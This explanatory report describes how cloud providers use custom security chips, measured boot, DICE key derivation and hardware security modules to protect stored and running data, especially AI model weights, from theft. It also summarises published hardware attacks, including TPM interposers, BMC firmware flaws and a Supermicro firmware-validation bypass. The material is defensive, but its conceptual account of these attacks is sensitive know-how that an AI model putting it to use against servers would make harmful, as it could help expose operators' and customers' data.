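# Secure hardware for cloud data centres: custom security chips, encryption engines and secure storage

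## What the hardware protects, and from whom

Secure hardware in a cloud data centre consists of the chips and cards that check a server as it starts, hold its encryption keys, and encrypt what it stores and sends. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft all design some of this hardware for their own servers. It serves every customer, including banks and hospitals, but has a particular use for companies that train AI models. A training run produces a file of model weights, the numbers that the model learned. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without paying for the training, and the owner cannot take the copy back.

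The size of a model's weights file is, by itself, weak protection against theft. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte (1 TB). Amazon's Ergo, whose weights are public, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to 聯合新聞網's *AWS re:Invent 登場 Trainium4與3SR雙晶片+代理式資安受矚目* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A single commercial drive can hold 1 TB, and so can the main memory of a large rented server. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) lists AWS machines with up to 3 TB of memory. It also reports that AWS's newest network card carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, a rate at which 1 TB takes five seconds to transfer, though a thief's route out of the building would normally be far slower.

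### One server, and the weights inside it

An AI server is a metal case containing a main board, which holds one or more general-purpose processors (CPUs) and removable memory modules. The CPUs run the operating system, and the memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Accelerators, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs, are chips built for AI computation. They do most of the arithmetic and usually have their own fast memory. Drives keep data while the power is off, and a network card connects the server to the rest of the data centre. PCIe, a high-speed internal connection, links the CPUs to the accelerators, drives and cards. Small flash chips hold firmware, the first code that each part runs.

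The server also contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which staff use to manage the server remotely. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes the start-up sequence of Google's machines, in which the CPU cannot start until the BMC releases it from reset. The BMC also has privileged connections for collecting debug data from the CPUs. Microsoft considers these connections a security concern because an attack through them bypasses the conventional defences.

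Suppose a company wants to run its trained model on a rented server. The weights start as a file in a storage system elsewhere in the data centre, on drives that other machines manage. When the server requests the file, the weights travel through switches and cables to the server's network card, which passes them over PCIe into main memory. The server may write a copy to a local drive so that it can load the model faster next time. The weights then cross PCIe again from main memory into the accelerators' memory, where they stay for as long as the model answers requests.

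*Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) uses the usual names for the three states of data: at rest on a drive, in transit on the network, and in use in memory and during computation. Encryption suits the first two because nobody has to read a file while it is on a drive or crossing a cable. Data in use is harder to protect because an accelerator multiplies the actual numbers, so at some point they exist unencrypted inside the chip. Unless the designers take extra steps, the numbers are also unencrypted in the memory around the chip, and a thief could steal them from either place.

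### Eight terms

Symmetric encryption uses one secret number, the key, both to scramble data and to unscramble it. With a good cipher, an operator can protect a terabyte of data by guarding a key of perhaps 32 bytes. In practice there are at least two keys, a data key that encrypts the weights and a wrapping key that encrypts the data key. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) specifies authenticated encryption, which also exposes any tampering with the data.

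A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from data of any length. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. A server can therefore identify a large piece of firmware by comparing a few dozen bytes. Measured boot uses this property by recording a hash of each piece of start-up code before it runs.

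Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and uses it to sign a file, and anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches both the signer and the file. Google's Titan chip checks the signature on a server's firmware this way before letting the server run it.

Each security check is only as reliable as the component that performs it. The chain of checks begins with the root of trust, a small piece of hardware that must work correctly because every later check depends on it. If the root of trust is faulty, none of those checks can be relied on, which is a good reason to keep it small.

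Attestation is a signed statement in which hardware identifies itself and the code it started, usually to another machine. At Google, for example, the key management service can check a machine's hardware identity and firmware before deciding whether to release keys to it. Attestation cannot show that the code is free of bugs.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without revealing them. A server sends it data to sign or decrypt and receives the result. An attacker who takes over the server can misuse the key while they have access, but cannot copy it.

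A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else running there, including the operator's own software. Running code inside a TEE is called confidential computing. The operator is not supposed to be able to read what is in the TEE, which is the reason to use one for model weights on a rented server.

An offload card is a separate computer that handles a server's networking, storage and encryption. Its encryption engines are fixed circuits that encrypt and decrypt data as it passes through, so the CPU doesn't have to.

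### Three kinds of attacker

Google Cloud groups potential attackers by the access they have. Insiders with physical access are staff and contractors who have a legitimate reason to open and repair servers. Insiders with logical access write, test and debug Google's software or support its customers. Outsiders with logical access have a foothold inside the cloud, sometimes because they rented a machine there. Google matches each group to particular targets.

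| Attacker | Target | The attack | Google's main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with physical access | Drive | Steal it and read it elsewhere | Encryption, with no lasting copy of the keys on the machine that has the drive |
| | Memory module | Freeze it so that the contents survive, then read it elsewhere (a "cold boot" attack) | Memory encryption |
| | USB or PCIe connector | Plug in a malicious device that runs code or copies data | Boards without the spare connectors; limits on what a PCIe device can read |
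| | Debug port | Attach a debugging tool and read what the CPU is processing | Hardware that measures and reports the debug settings |
| | Network cable | Tap it and copy the traffic | Encryption on the offload card |
| | Firmware | Install altered start-up code at the factory, in transit or on site | Firmware checks by a root of trust |
| Insider with logical access | Customers' virtual machines and their hosts | Log in with staff credentials | No staff login; access only through defined interfaces |
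| | Router | Take control of it and read the traffic | The same encryption as for a tapped cable |
| | Firmware | Push a defective version, or an old one with known holes | Rejection of unauthorised and revoked versions |
| Outsider with logical access | Shared server | Infer other customers' data or keys from side effects such as timing | Software fixes, and checks that every machine has them |
| | Shared drive | Use direct access to infer other customers' data | Encryption, with separate keys where customers do not share a resource |
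| | Whole rented server | Search every component for one that can hide malicious code until the next customer arrives | Firmware checks between customers |

Half the rows in the table concern an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Google's data centres have metal detectors that can catch someone carrying out a drive, but Google designed its storage encryption to protect data even if a drive is lost or stolen. Relying on encryption first and physical custody second seems right for model weights too, because they take up so little space.

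Google notes that external attackers commonly begin by compromising the account of a real employee or contractor, which gives them an insider's logical access. The distinction between insiders and outsiders is therefore less sharp than the table suggests, and a defence that assumes honest staff also fails against a fair number of outsiders.

Tampering before delivery does not fit the scheme well. Google classes it under the physical insider, though a worker at a supplier's factory is not really an insider. When Microsoft introduced its Cerberus security chip in 2017, it treated supply-chain attacks as a separate threat, alongside malicious insiders, malware that exploits software bugs, and compromised firmware. Microsoft has also described how a server moves through chip production, assembly, integration and transit, and it counts each handover as a chance to alter firmware or hardware. An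 owner of weights could therefore rent a machine that was compromised before the cloud provider first switched it on.

The table omits two possible thieves. One is an employee of the weight owner who has permission to read the file, and no chip in the provider's server will stop a login the owner authorised. The other is the provider itself, acting as a company or under a government's orders. Google designs the boards, approves the firmware and decides which machines may do production work, so most of these defences restrain individual Google employees rather than the company. Confidential computing goes further and is meant to isolate a customer's work from Google's administrative access. Google's categories also don't distinguish attackers by skill, unlike the security levels of the research organisation RAND, which run from amateur attackers (SL1) to the most capable states (SL5).

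### Why the providers built their own chips

A cloud server can do its networking, storage and encryption in software on the main CPU, without new chips, and for years that was normal. A program called the hypervisor controls the server and divides it into virtual machines so that several customers (tenants) can share it. AWS used an existing hypervisor called Xen. According to *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Xen and the management work around it took up as much as 30% of a server's resources.

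The first motive was commercial, because AWS cannot sell capacity that the hypervisor uses. Delays also mattered. One AWS customer, a satellite operator, needed a response to each network packet within 150 microseconds, which AWS says traditional hypervisors could not deliver. The storage load has grown too. Microsoft gives its Azure Boost offload system a top speed of 36 gigabytes per second from local drives and 14 from remote storage, so 1 TB of weights would load in about 28 seconds or 71 seconds, respectively. Handling data in software at those rates would use up CPU capacity.

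Isolation is the motive that bears most directly on theft. If the hypervisor holds the storage keys and runs on the same CPU as the tenants, a tenant who breaks out of a virtual machine may reach the keys. AWS moved the keys to offload cards. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* says that the keys for storage and network traffic exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, where neither AWS operators nor customers' code can reach them. The remaining hypervisor has no network software, general-purpose file system or command line, which leaves an intruder with few tools. The cards still usually share a case and power supply with the main board. The isolation also doesn't protect the weights, because a card that decrypts a drive's contents passes them to the server in readable form, so they need some other protection in memory.

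Renting out bare-metal servers made a separate chip almost unavoidable. Some customers want a whole server without the provider's hypervisor, because their software licence requires it or because they run their own, as VMware does on AWS. The provider's hypervisor normally stops tenants from rewriting the firmware. Without it, a tenant has full control of the main CPU and could leave altered firmware for the next tenant. AWS therefore put a chip on the main board that blocks firmware writes from the tenant, whatever the CPU is running.

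The last motive was control of the supply chain. Savagaonkar and Porter write that Google designed Titan's logic in-house to reduce the chance of hardware backdoors. This helps protect against a dishonest chip designer but does less against a dishonest factory, and outsiders have to trust a proprietary chip they can't check. The providers have partly acknowledged this lack of transparency by publishing some of their designs.

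Nearly all the evidence for these benefits comes from the companies that sell the hardware, and they do not always describe it with the same care. All Things Distributed claimed that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, shows that the Nitro System has no bugs. AWS's technical documentation reports a much narrower result, a proof that one piece of code, which reads control messages from the network, is free of memory-safety errors. That proof is a real achievement, but it does not rule out other kinds of errors in that code or bugs elsewhere in the system.

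### How the parts arrived

AWS began the design work in 2012. It moved network processing onto a card in 2013, then did the same for remote storage in 2014 with the chip company Annapurna Labs. Amazon bought Annapurna early in 2015. The C5 server type completed the change in 2017. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* explains that C5 removed "Dom0", the privileged software on the main CPU that had handled devices for all the tenants. AWS (2024) states that every server type it has launched for rent since the beginning of 2018 is built on the Nitro System.

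Google and Microsoft both announced their security hardware in 2017, and both focused first on protecting firmware rather than increasing speed. Google presented Titan at its cloud conference and explained how it worked that August. Microsoft introduced Cerberus in November as an open standard. Azure Boost, Microsoft's counterpart to the AWS cards, became generally available on 15 November 2023, according to the company's *GA* (2023).

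By then the companies had begun to share some of the basic design work. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust built into a processor or accelerator, so an attacker cannot reach it by tampering with wires on the board. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* announced Caliptra's first release, version 0.5, to the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-centre hardware designs. Microsoft names AMD, Google and NVIDIA as collaborators. Google's 2024 description of its hardware includes Caliptra.

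In 2025, Microsoft put an HSM of its own design into all new Azure servers. Earlier servers had called a central cluster over the network. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* reports that the company opened the firmware to outside review in April 2026 and published an independent audit with it. Kishan (2026) reports in *Ignite 2026* that every virtual machine running on Microsoft's Cobalt 200 processor includes Azure Boost. AWS's chief executive presented the seventh generation of Nitro on 1 December 2026, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*.

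By function, the three sets of parts line up roughly like this:

| Function | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and firmware checks | Nitro Controller, Nitro Security Chip | Titan, Caliptra | Cerberus, Caliptra |
| Network and storage offload, with encryption | Nitro Cards | Titanium offload processors | Azure Boost |
| Protection of keys | Protected memory on the Nitro Cards | Cloud HSM; credentials bound to each Titan chip | Azure Integrated HSM in each new server; central Managed HSM |
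| Server management | Nitro Controller | Custom motherboards with a restricted BMC | Datacenter Secure Control Module |
| Isolation of running work | Nitro Hypervisor | Confidential Computing | Azure confidential computing |

The bottom row mixes two kinds of protection. The Nitro Hypervisor is software that keeps tenants apart on an ordinary processor. The Google and Microsoft entries are TEEs, which depend on features of the processor or accelerator itself. Kelly lists Azure's as running on AMD, Intel and NVIDIA chips. Even a provider with a full set of its own security chips may therefore depend on another company's processors or accelerators when weights are in the state that is hardest to protect.

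## Starting a server in a known state

The first code to run on a server can alter everything that runs after it. Altered firmware can load an altered operating system, and a customer's security software may not detect either change because it runs on top of both. The checks therefore have to start outside the main processors, before those processors run any code. Another chip can inspect the firmware while a reset signal keeps the processors from running.

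### The AWS start-up sequence

On an AWS server, the Nitro Controller does the inspecting. It is the main Nitro offload card and the root of trust for the whole machine. It has its own processor and an encrypted solid-state drive that holds the firmware for the rest of the server. AWS gives the order of events:

1. The Controller runs its boot ROM, code that the factory fixed permanently into the chip. The boot ROM measures and verifies the next piece of firmware, which sits in a flash chip attached to the Controller.
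2. If nothing has changed, keys locked in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores measurements and keys, let the Controller decrypt the data it needs to continue. If something has changed, the data stay encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.
3. The Controller checks the BIOS, which is the firmware that starts the main processors, then the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware.
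4. The Controller instructs the Nitro Security Chip, which sits on the main board and controls its reset pins, to release the CPUs and the BMC.
5. If the server is going to host virtual machines, the Controller supplies a known-good copy of the hypervisor on what appears to the main board as a read-only boot drive.

Delaying the BMC's startup is as important as delaying the CPUs', because altered BMC firmware could otherwise run before anything checked it.

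The boot sequence depends on the boot ROM, which AWS cannot patch after manufacture. A signature check cannot catch a bug there, because authentic code can still contain errors. AWS has therefore applied formal verification to the start-up code too.

Once the server is running, the Nitro Security Chip also protects its firmware, which is stored in flash chips and other small memories. The processors reach these memories over slow management connections such as the SPI bus, and the Security Chip intercepts every operation on those connections. On a bare-metal server, it therefore blocks a tenant's command to rewrite the firmware. Legitimate updates go through the Nitro Controller. The Security Chip also sits on the fast connection between the BMC and the CPU, so AWS can restrict what passes between them.

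Starting a server in a known state defends against an attack that researchers have carried out. In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium put malicious BMC firmware on a rented bare-metal cloud server and showed that it could survive a change of tenant. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* recalls this work, which the company called Cloudborne.

### Titan, between the flash and the processor

Google puts its Titan chip on the SPI bus between a processor and the flash chip that holds that processor's firmware. All the firmware has to pass through Titan, so Titan can read every byte before the processor does. Google's *Titan hardware chip* explains that the processor may be a CPU, a BMC or an accelerator. An earlier Google paper, *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, describes trials of the same arrangement with an Intel chipset, a BMC and a network card.

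When the power comes on, Titan holds the processor in reset and runs its own boot ROM. It tests its memory for tampering, then verifies and loads its own firmware. That firmware checks the signature on the contents of the processor's flash chip, and Titan lets the processor read the flash and start only after the check succeeds. Google calls this first-instruction integrity, meaning that it can identify the code a machine ran from the first instruction. Titan repeats the signature check whenever someone tries to update the firmware.

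An attacker could also try to substitute a fake Titan chip. Google's defence starts at the factory, where an automated handler sets up each new chip in a room with four cameras and nobody inside. The new chip generates its own secret and burns it into fuses, tiny links that a chip can change only once. A second Titan chip, which never receives the secret, signs a record of the new chip's public key, and Google stores the record in a database. A server whose chip doesn't match the database can't pass as genuine. The signing chip keeps its private key only in memory that needs power, so the key would be erased if someone unplugged the chip to take it out of the room.

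### Stopping bad code or recording it

Titan's signature check is an example of verified boot, in which the hardware runs only code with a valid signature. Measured boot runs the code regardless and records hashes of it, which another system later uses to decide whether to trust the machine.

Verified boot stops code without a valid signature before it can do damage, and it needs no network connection. But it accepts anything ever signed with the owner's key, including old versions with known vulnerabilities. Measured boot distinguishes one version from another and produces evidence that the operator can show to outsiders. A customer needs this evidence before releasing a key to a rented machine. However, the record protects nothing unless someone checks it and can act on the result.

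Google uses both. Each production machine has a credential, a key pair with a certificate, that it must use to talk to other machines. Google stores the credential on the machine's disk, encrypted under a key that Titan controls. Titan decrypts it only if the measurements match a policy naming the permitted software. Engineers call this sealing. A machine that started the wrong firmware can't decrypt its credential, so it can't join its cluster or receive any work until an automated system repairs it. Other machines don't need to examine a machine's measurements, because it can use its credential only if it passed.

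### How one changed byte changes every later key

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) builds the measurements into the keys themselves. It is a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, and Titan uses a similar scheme. The chip starts with a secret unique to it. Before each piece of code runs, the stage before it calculates

new secret = F(old secret, hash of the next code)

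where F is a keyed hash function that nobody knows how to run backwards. Each stage derives its keys from its own secret. It hands over the new secret and withholds the old one, so a later stage cannot go back and recalculate what it would have received with different code.

An example with small numbers shows the effect. Suppose every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 101. Each stage of firmware is three bytes long (*a*, *b* and *c*), and its hash is 3*a* + 5*b* + 7*c*. Each new secret is the square of (old secret + hash), and the device secret is 42. The machine seals a number by adding the stage 2 secret to it and unseals it by subtracting that secret. With the original firmware, the stage 2 secret is 77, so the number 25 becomes 25 + 77 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. The machine stores the 1 on its disk.

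| | Original firmware | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 code | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 21, 30 |
| Stage 1 hash | 37 | 42 |
| Stage 1 secret | 80 | 87 |
| Stage 2 code | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Stage 2 hash | 94 | 94 |
| Stage 2 secret | 77 | 37 |
| Result of unsealing the stored 1 | 25 | 65 |

The stage 2 code is the same in both columns, but its secret differs because it depends on the stage 1 secret. The altered machine gets 65 instead of 25. With authenticated encryption, it would get an error rather than a wrong number. This toy example is easy to break because it has only 101 possible secrets, whereas real designs use secrets hundreds of bits long.

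Caliptra, the open-source root of trust from the previous section, uses DICE. It derives keys from the chip's code, its debug settings and its owner's public key, according to *Caliptra*, the specification from CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that maintains the design. If a technician unlocks a debug port that can read a customer's data, the chip derives different keys at the next start even though the firmware is identical.

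A legitimate update changes the hash just as an attack does, and would lock the machine out of its own data. When Google updates a machine's operating system, it issues a new credential sealed to the new version and revokes the old one. For Titan's own firmware, it uses versioned keys. Version 7 of the firmware, for example, can obtain the keys for versions 1 to 7 but not the key for version 8. One way to do this is to make each key the hash of the next version's key, so that firmware can compute older keys from its own but can't reverse the hash to get newer ones. Updated firmware can then still read old data, but old firmware can't read anything sealed after the update.

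DICE depends on the first secret staying secret. A thief who copied it at the factory could later impersonate the chip. Caliptra partly addresses this by letting the buyer add fresh random data, in two 16-byte slots of fuses, when the chip arrives. The chip then derives a new identity that the thief can't calculate. According to the specification, the buyer must be sure they are communicating with the real chip when they register the new identity, and the method doesn't protect a chip if someone reads its fuses after the buyer has filled the slots, for example during a repair.

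### What an attacker on the circuit board can do

Titan and the usual kind of TPM are separate chips, so their messages to the processor travel along wires on the board. An attacker with physical access can insert a device, known as an interposer, into those wires to read and change the messages. A Google engineer's OSFC talk, *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, put the cost of the equipment at under $30, which almost any insider who can open a server could afford.

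According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), the attacker can replace the true measurements sent to a TPM with false ones, so that a machine with a compromised operating system appears to have started correctly. They can also send the TPM their own commands and have it use or reveal the secrets it holds. They can also supply the processor with different firmware from the version the security chip approved. Google includes this kind of attacker in its threat model and says the aim would be to obtain a machine's decrypted credential.

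Caliptra doesn't have this weakness, because it sits inside the processor or accelerator package. The attacker can still deliver bad firmware to the package from outside, but Caliptra records the firmware's hash and derives different keys from it. The attacker can't suppress that record from the board, so a remote system that checks the signed measurements will detect the difference.

Even so, a built-in root of trust mostly detects bad firmware. CHIPS Alliance concedes that someone with physical access can easily defeat update and recovery functions wherever they are located. In Caliptra's simpler, passive mode, the host chip's start-up code takes the measurements and stores them in Caliptra, so a careless chip designer could still leave something unmeasured. In a newer mode, Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole host chip and authorises the firmware. In both modes, the specification's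 threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip package.

Separate chips still have advantages. A provider can use the same chip alongside processors from several manufacturers, and can replace it without waiting for a new processor. A separate chip can also restore a damaged machine, and Google Cloud says that its latest boards can rebuild all their firmware from a single working Titan. Google therefore uses both Titan and Caliptra. Under the Trusted Computing Group's draft, the processor would use its DICE identity to open an encrypted session with the separate chip, and a remote verifier would check that the session connects the right two chips. The draft was still out for public comment in May 2026, with a warning not to design products from it.

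The draft also points out that an interposer attack may not require physical access. Some boards already have a small programmable chip on the wires between the processor and the TPM, and an attacker who takes over that chip remotely could carry out the same attack.

### Closed and open designs

Nitro and Titan are proprietary. Caliptra and OpenTitan are open source, and anyone can read the circuit design and the firmware.

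Caliptra is small compared with a server processor. Kelly counts 1,640,145 logic gates in it, with cryptography taking up about 62% of the area. Adams Bridge, the engine for post-quantum cryptography, has 521,368 gates, almost a third of the total and more than four times as many as Caliptra's own processor. Caliptra includes it because someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures commonly used today, including those on firmware. Caliptra signs each of its certificates with both a conventional method and a post-quantum one, so it needs an engine for each. CHIPS Alliance (2025) reports that version 2.1, released in October 2025, added post-quantum key exchange and protection against side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing and power use. It also introduced an extension for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives.

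According to the CHIPS Alliance's slides, also titled *Caliptra*, anyone may contribute to the design or use it, but AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. Customers can't tell from the published files whether a factory built the same circuit. The specification leaves the physical layout, its defences and the set-up of finished chips to each manufacturer. Independent experts can usefully check an open design for mistakes, but the customer still has to trust the factory.

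OpenTitan grew out of Google's experience with Titan, and the non-profit company lowRISC maintains it. It comes in two forms, a separate chip called Earl Grey and a block called Darjeeling that is built into a larger chip. Both are in commercial devices, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026). The chip maker Nuvoton produces the first OpenTitan part, and Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that it was shipping in Chromebooks. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow?* identifies the first two models as Dell laptops and notes that the chip's performance and reliability had not yet been independently shown.

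Google also said in March that it was preparing OpenTitan for its data centres and expected to deploy it there later in 2026. In June, the timeline on OpenTitan's website listed no data-centre deployment, and its latest milestone was still the Chromebook launch. Google Cloud's 2024 description of its hardware lists OpenTitan alongside the Titan chips, but the March announcement suggests that Google's servers were not yet using OpenTitan.

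### How the checks fail

A rollback attack reinstalls an old firmware version with a known vulnerability. A simple signature check accepts the old version because the manufacturer signed it. Titan's firmware carries a security version number that Google raises whenever it fixes a vulnerability, and Titan can also reject server firmware that Google has revoked. By contrast, Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, a report for the security company Binarly, found that a Supermicro server board accepted a downgrade of its BMC firmware from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33.

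Even genuine, up-to-date firmware can be insecure. On 11 March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC, the BMC software used in many makes of server. The flaw let a remote attacker take full administrative control without logging in. AMI rated its severity at 10.0, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence of active attacks. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives US federal agencies until 16 July to apply the manufacturer's fix or stop using the product.

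Verified boot would not have prevented these attacks, because the vulnerable firmware was what AMI had released. Start-up checks could still have limited the damage. A root of trust that covers the BMC would catch an intruder's changes to the firmware at the next restart, and the operator could use measurements to identify servers still running the vulnerable version. Isolating the BMC from attackers also helps. AWS connects it to a private network among the Nitro cards, and Google routes management traffic for third-party machines through its own offload processors. A smaller provider renting out standard GPU servers may have neither, so a weight owner should ask such a provider how it isolates its BMCs and how quickly it patches them.

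Such an intrusion may be hard to notice because, as Eclypsium points out, the BMC runs outside the operating system, where ordinary security software can't monitor it. An attacker who wants to cause damage could force endless restarts or destroy components with excess voltage, and the operator would soon know. Someone stealing weights, though, would have good reason to leave the machine running normally. If a start-up check detects the intrusion, the server drops out of service, which at least the provider will notice.

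The Supermicro case is the most troubling of these because the fault was in the checking itself. Nvidia's security researchers found that the BMC could accept a malicious firmware update as genuine, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. Ivanov got round the fix and found a similar flaw in other models, which he disclosed that September. The underlying mistake was that the BMC relied on information inside the uploaded file to decide which parts of the file to check. An attacker needed administrative access to the BMC, but Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that an attacker could also trick a legitimate administrator into installing the file.

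One of the affected boards had a root-of-trust feature, but the attack bypassed that too. At start-up the hardware checked only the bootloader, the small program that loads the BMC's operating system. It did not check the operating system itself, so Ivanov's altered version ran without triggering an alarm. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a hardware root of trust that covers only the first step of start-up, so buyers should ask which components it verifies.

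Supermicro's second round of fixes also failed. The third, in January 2026, held up when Ivanov examined it on two boards (*Have you patched?*, 2026). It restricts where each part of the firmware may sit in the file, which also stops downgrades to the vulnerable versions. Ivanov still criticised Supermicro for not replacing its signing keys, because the old versions carry valid signatures and only the new layout rules keep them out. He also objected that on one board the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, although the previous one ran in a more protected area. An attacker who already has full control of the BMC might therefore be able to bypass it.

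## Keeping encryption keys in dedicated hardware

A server that has started correctly still needs a key to read encrypted weights. Keeping the key in a file on the same server is simplest, but an intruder could then copy both. A hardware security module (HSM) avoids that risk, but it would be slow at encrypting a whole weights file, so operators send it only the data key to encrypt.

### Why the HSM handles only 32 bytes

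Suppose a company has saved a 1 TB checkpoint, which is a copy of a model's weights at one point in training. To encrypt the checkpoint, the company's server takes four steps:

1. It generates a random data key of 32 bytes.
2. It encrypts the checkpoint with the data key, using its own processor or an encryption engine.
3. It sends the data key to the HSM over an encrypted connection. The HSM encrypts the data key under a wrapping key, which stays inside the HSM, and returns the result.
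4. It stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted checkpoint and erases the readable data key from memory.

To load the model later, a server sends the wrapped key to the HSM, which returns the unwrapped 32-byte key if the access policy allows it. The server itself then decrypts the one-terabyte model.

An HSM that could encrypt 100 megabytes per second would need nearly three hours for the whole checkpoint, whereas wrapping the 32-byte data key takes the same time for any size of model. With AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, the wrapped key is 60 bytes long. The extra 28 bytes are a 12-byte number that must never repeat under the same key and a 16-byte tag used to detect tampering. AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 68.7 gigabytes in one operation, so the server has to cut the checkpoint into at least 15 pieces. They can all use the same data key if each has a different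 12-byte number.

Wrapping also makes the wrapping key quick to replace, because the HSM only has to unwrap the 32-byte data key and wrap it again. Replacing the wrapping key doesn't help if a thief already has the data key. The company would then have to encrypt the whole checkpoint under a new data key, and the thief could still read any copy of the old file.

The access policy lists which people and machines may request each operation. It might let the machines that serve the model unwrap its data key but refuse the engineers who manage the storage system. It can also require attestation from the requesting machine. A thief then needs both the encrypted file and permission to unwrap its key. If one administrator's account gives access to both, encryption adds little protection against someone who takes over that account.

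### Three places to put the HSM

In the oldest arrangement, servers send requests over the data centre's network to a cluster of HSMs. Kelly describes such clusters as hard to scale and impractical for some workloads. In Azure Cloud HSM, a current example, Microsoft synchronises keys across three HSMs so that the service can survive a failure, and customers' applications call the HSMs through standard programming interfaces.

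A cloud key service puts software in front of the HSMs. The customer refers to a key by name, and the service handles logins, access policy and logging. Azure offers Key Vault Premium, where customers share a pool of HSMs, and Managed HSM, where each customer has its own. Microsoft has updated the shared pool with adapters from the chip company Marvell, so a provider's key service may depend on another company's HSM. Managed HSM offers key attestation, which lets a customer check that a key originated in a certified HSM and is stored there. In *General Availability*, a post on Microsoft's community site, chenkaren (2025) recommends attestation to customers who want assurance that even the cloud provider can't access their keys.

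*Securing Azure infrastructure with silicon innovation* (Russinovich, 2024) describes a trade-off between speed and security when keys are kept in a central hardware security module (HSM). A program can leave its key in the HSM and wait for the network every time it uses the key. Or, if the policy permits, it can load the key into its own memory, where the key is faster to use but easier to steal. Microsoft addresses this trade-off by putting an HSM in every server.

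| | Central cluster | Cloud key service | HSM in every server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure example | Azure Cloud HSM | Key Vault Premium, Managed HSM | Azure Integrated HSM |
| Network call for each use of a key | Yes | Yes | No, once the key is loaded |
| Permanent home for keys | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who sets up access | Mostly the customer | The customer, through the provider's software | The customer's virtual machine, on a chip the provider installed |
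| Main drawback | More work for the customer, and harder to expand | A fault or break-in can affect many customers | Many more devices within reach of data-centre staff |

A company could reasonably use a cloud key service for the wrapping key and an HSM in the server for keys that its programs use constantly.

### Azure Integrated HSM

Microsoft's *Azure integrated hardware security module overview* describes the chip as a key cache. It holds a virtual machine's keys while the machine is running and loses them when the machine restarts, so someone who steals a switched-off server shouldn't find the customer's keys in the chip. The permanent copies must be kept elsewhere, such as in Managed HSM, so the central service must still be available whenever a server starts.

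A virtual machine reaches the chip through NVMe, the interface that fast drives use. The customer installs a driver and a plug-in for Windows's built-in cryptography functions. When a program calls one of those functions with a key the chip holds, the chip does the calculation and returns the result. This avoids releasing keys into the program's environment, according to *Microsoft Azure Introduces Azure Integrated HSM* (simranparkhe, 2025). The hardware divides the chip into isolated partitions, so one customer's workload can't use another's keys.

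The chip can encrypt and decrypt with AES, and sign with RSA and elliptic-curve keys. It can also import keys safely by unwrapping ones that another system has encrypted with RSA. Microsoft's list of supported operations has no post-quantum methods. This gap matters more for RSA than for wrapping with 256-bit AES, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers.

Microsoft emphasises the latency saving but doesn't quantify it in any of its announcements. If a call to a central HSM takes one millisecond, the single unwrap needed to load a 1 TB checkpoint adds almost nothing to the 28 seconds or more that the file takes to arrive. Even with a separate data key for every gigabyte, 1,000 consecutive unwraps would add only one second. The saving is far more useful to a web service that has to sign thousands of messages a second.

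For weights, the better reason to use a local HSM is to keep the data key out of the server's ordinary memory. But if the key never leaves the chip, the chip has to decrypt the whole terabyte of weights, and Microsoft hasn't said how fast it could do that. If the chip hands the key to the server, the key ends up in ordinary memory and the owner gains little from the local HSM.

The chip also had limits that ruled out many AI workloads. In May 2026, Microsoft supported it only on Windows Server, on four series of general-purpose machines with AMD processors and at least eight virtual cores, and customers had to opt in. Linux support was "coming soon". Confidential virtual machines could not use the chip, although Russinovich had announced it for both confidential and general-purpose ones. Companies running their models on Linux servers with GPUs therefore couldn't use the chip directly, even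 if their servers contained one. Microsoft says that some of its own services, including storage encryption, use the chip without any action by the customer.

Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, published on 30 April 2026, shows how the chip divides its work. One processor starts the chip securely and handles attestation, using code based on Cerberus, Microsoft's earlier root of trust. A second manages keys and runs code written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Three more handle traffic to and from the server and run code written in C, which lacks those protections. Anyone can read this code and build the firmware from it. Microsoft also announced plans to publish the driver and other software, and to start an Open Compute Project group to work on the hardware design. Customers still need attestation to know which firmware a particular chip is running.

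### What a Level 3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption. It has four security levels. An accredited laboratory tests each product, then the US standards agency NIST reviews the results and issues a certificate jointly with its Canadian counterpart.

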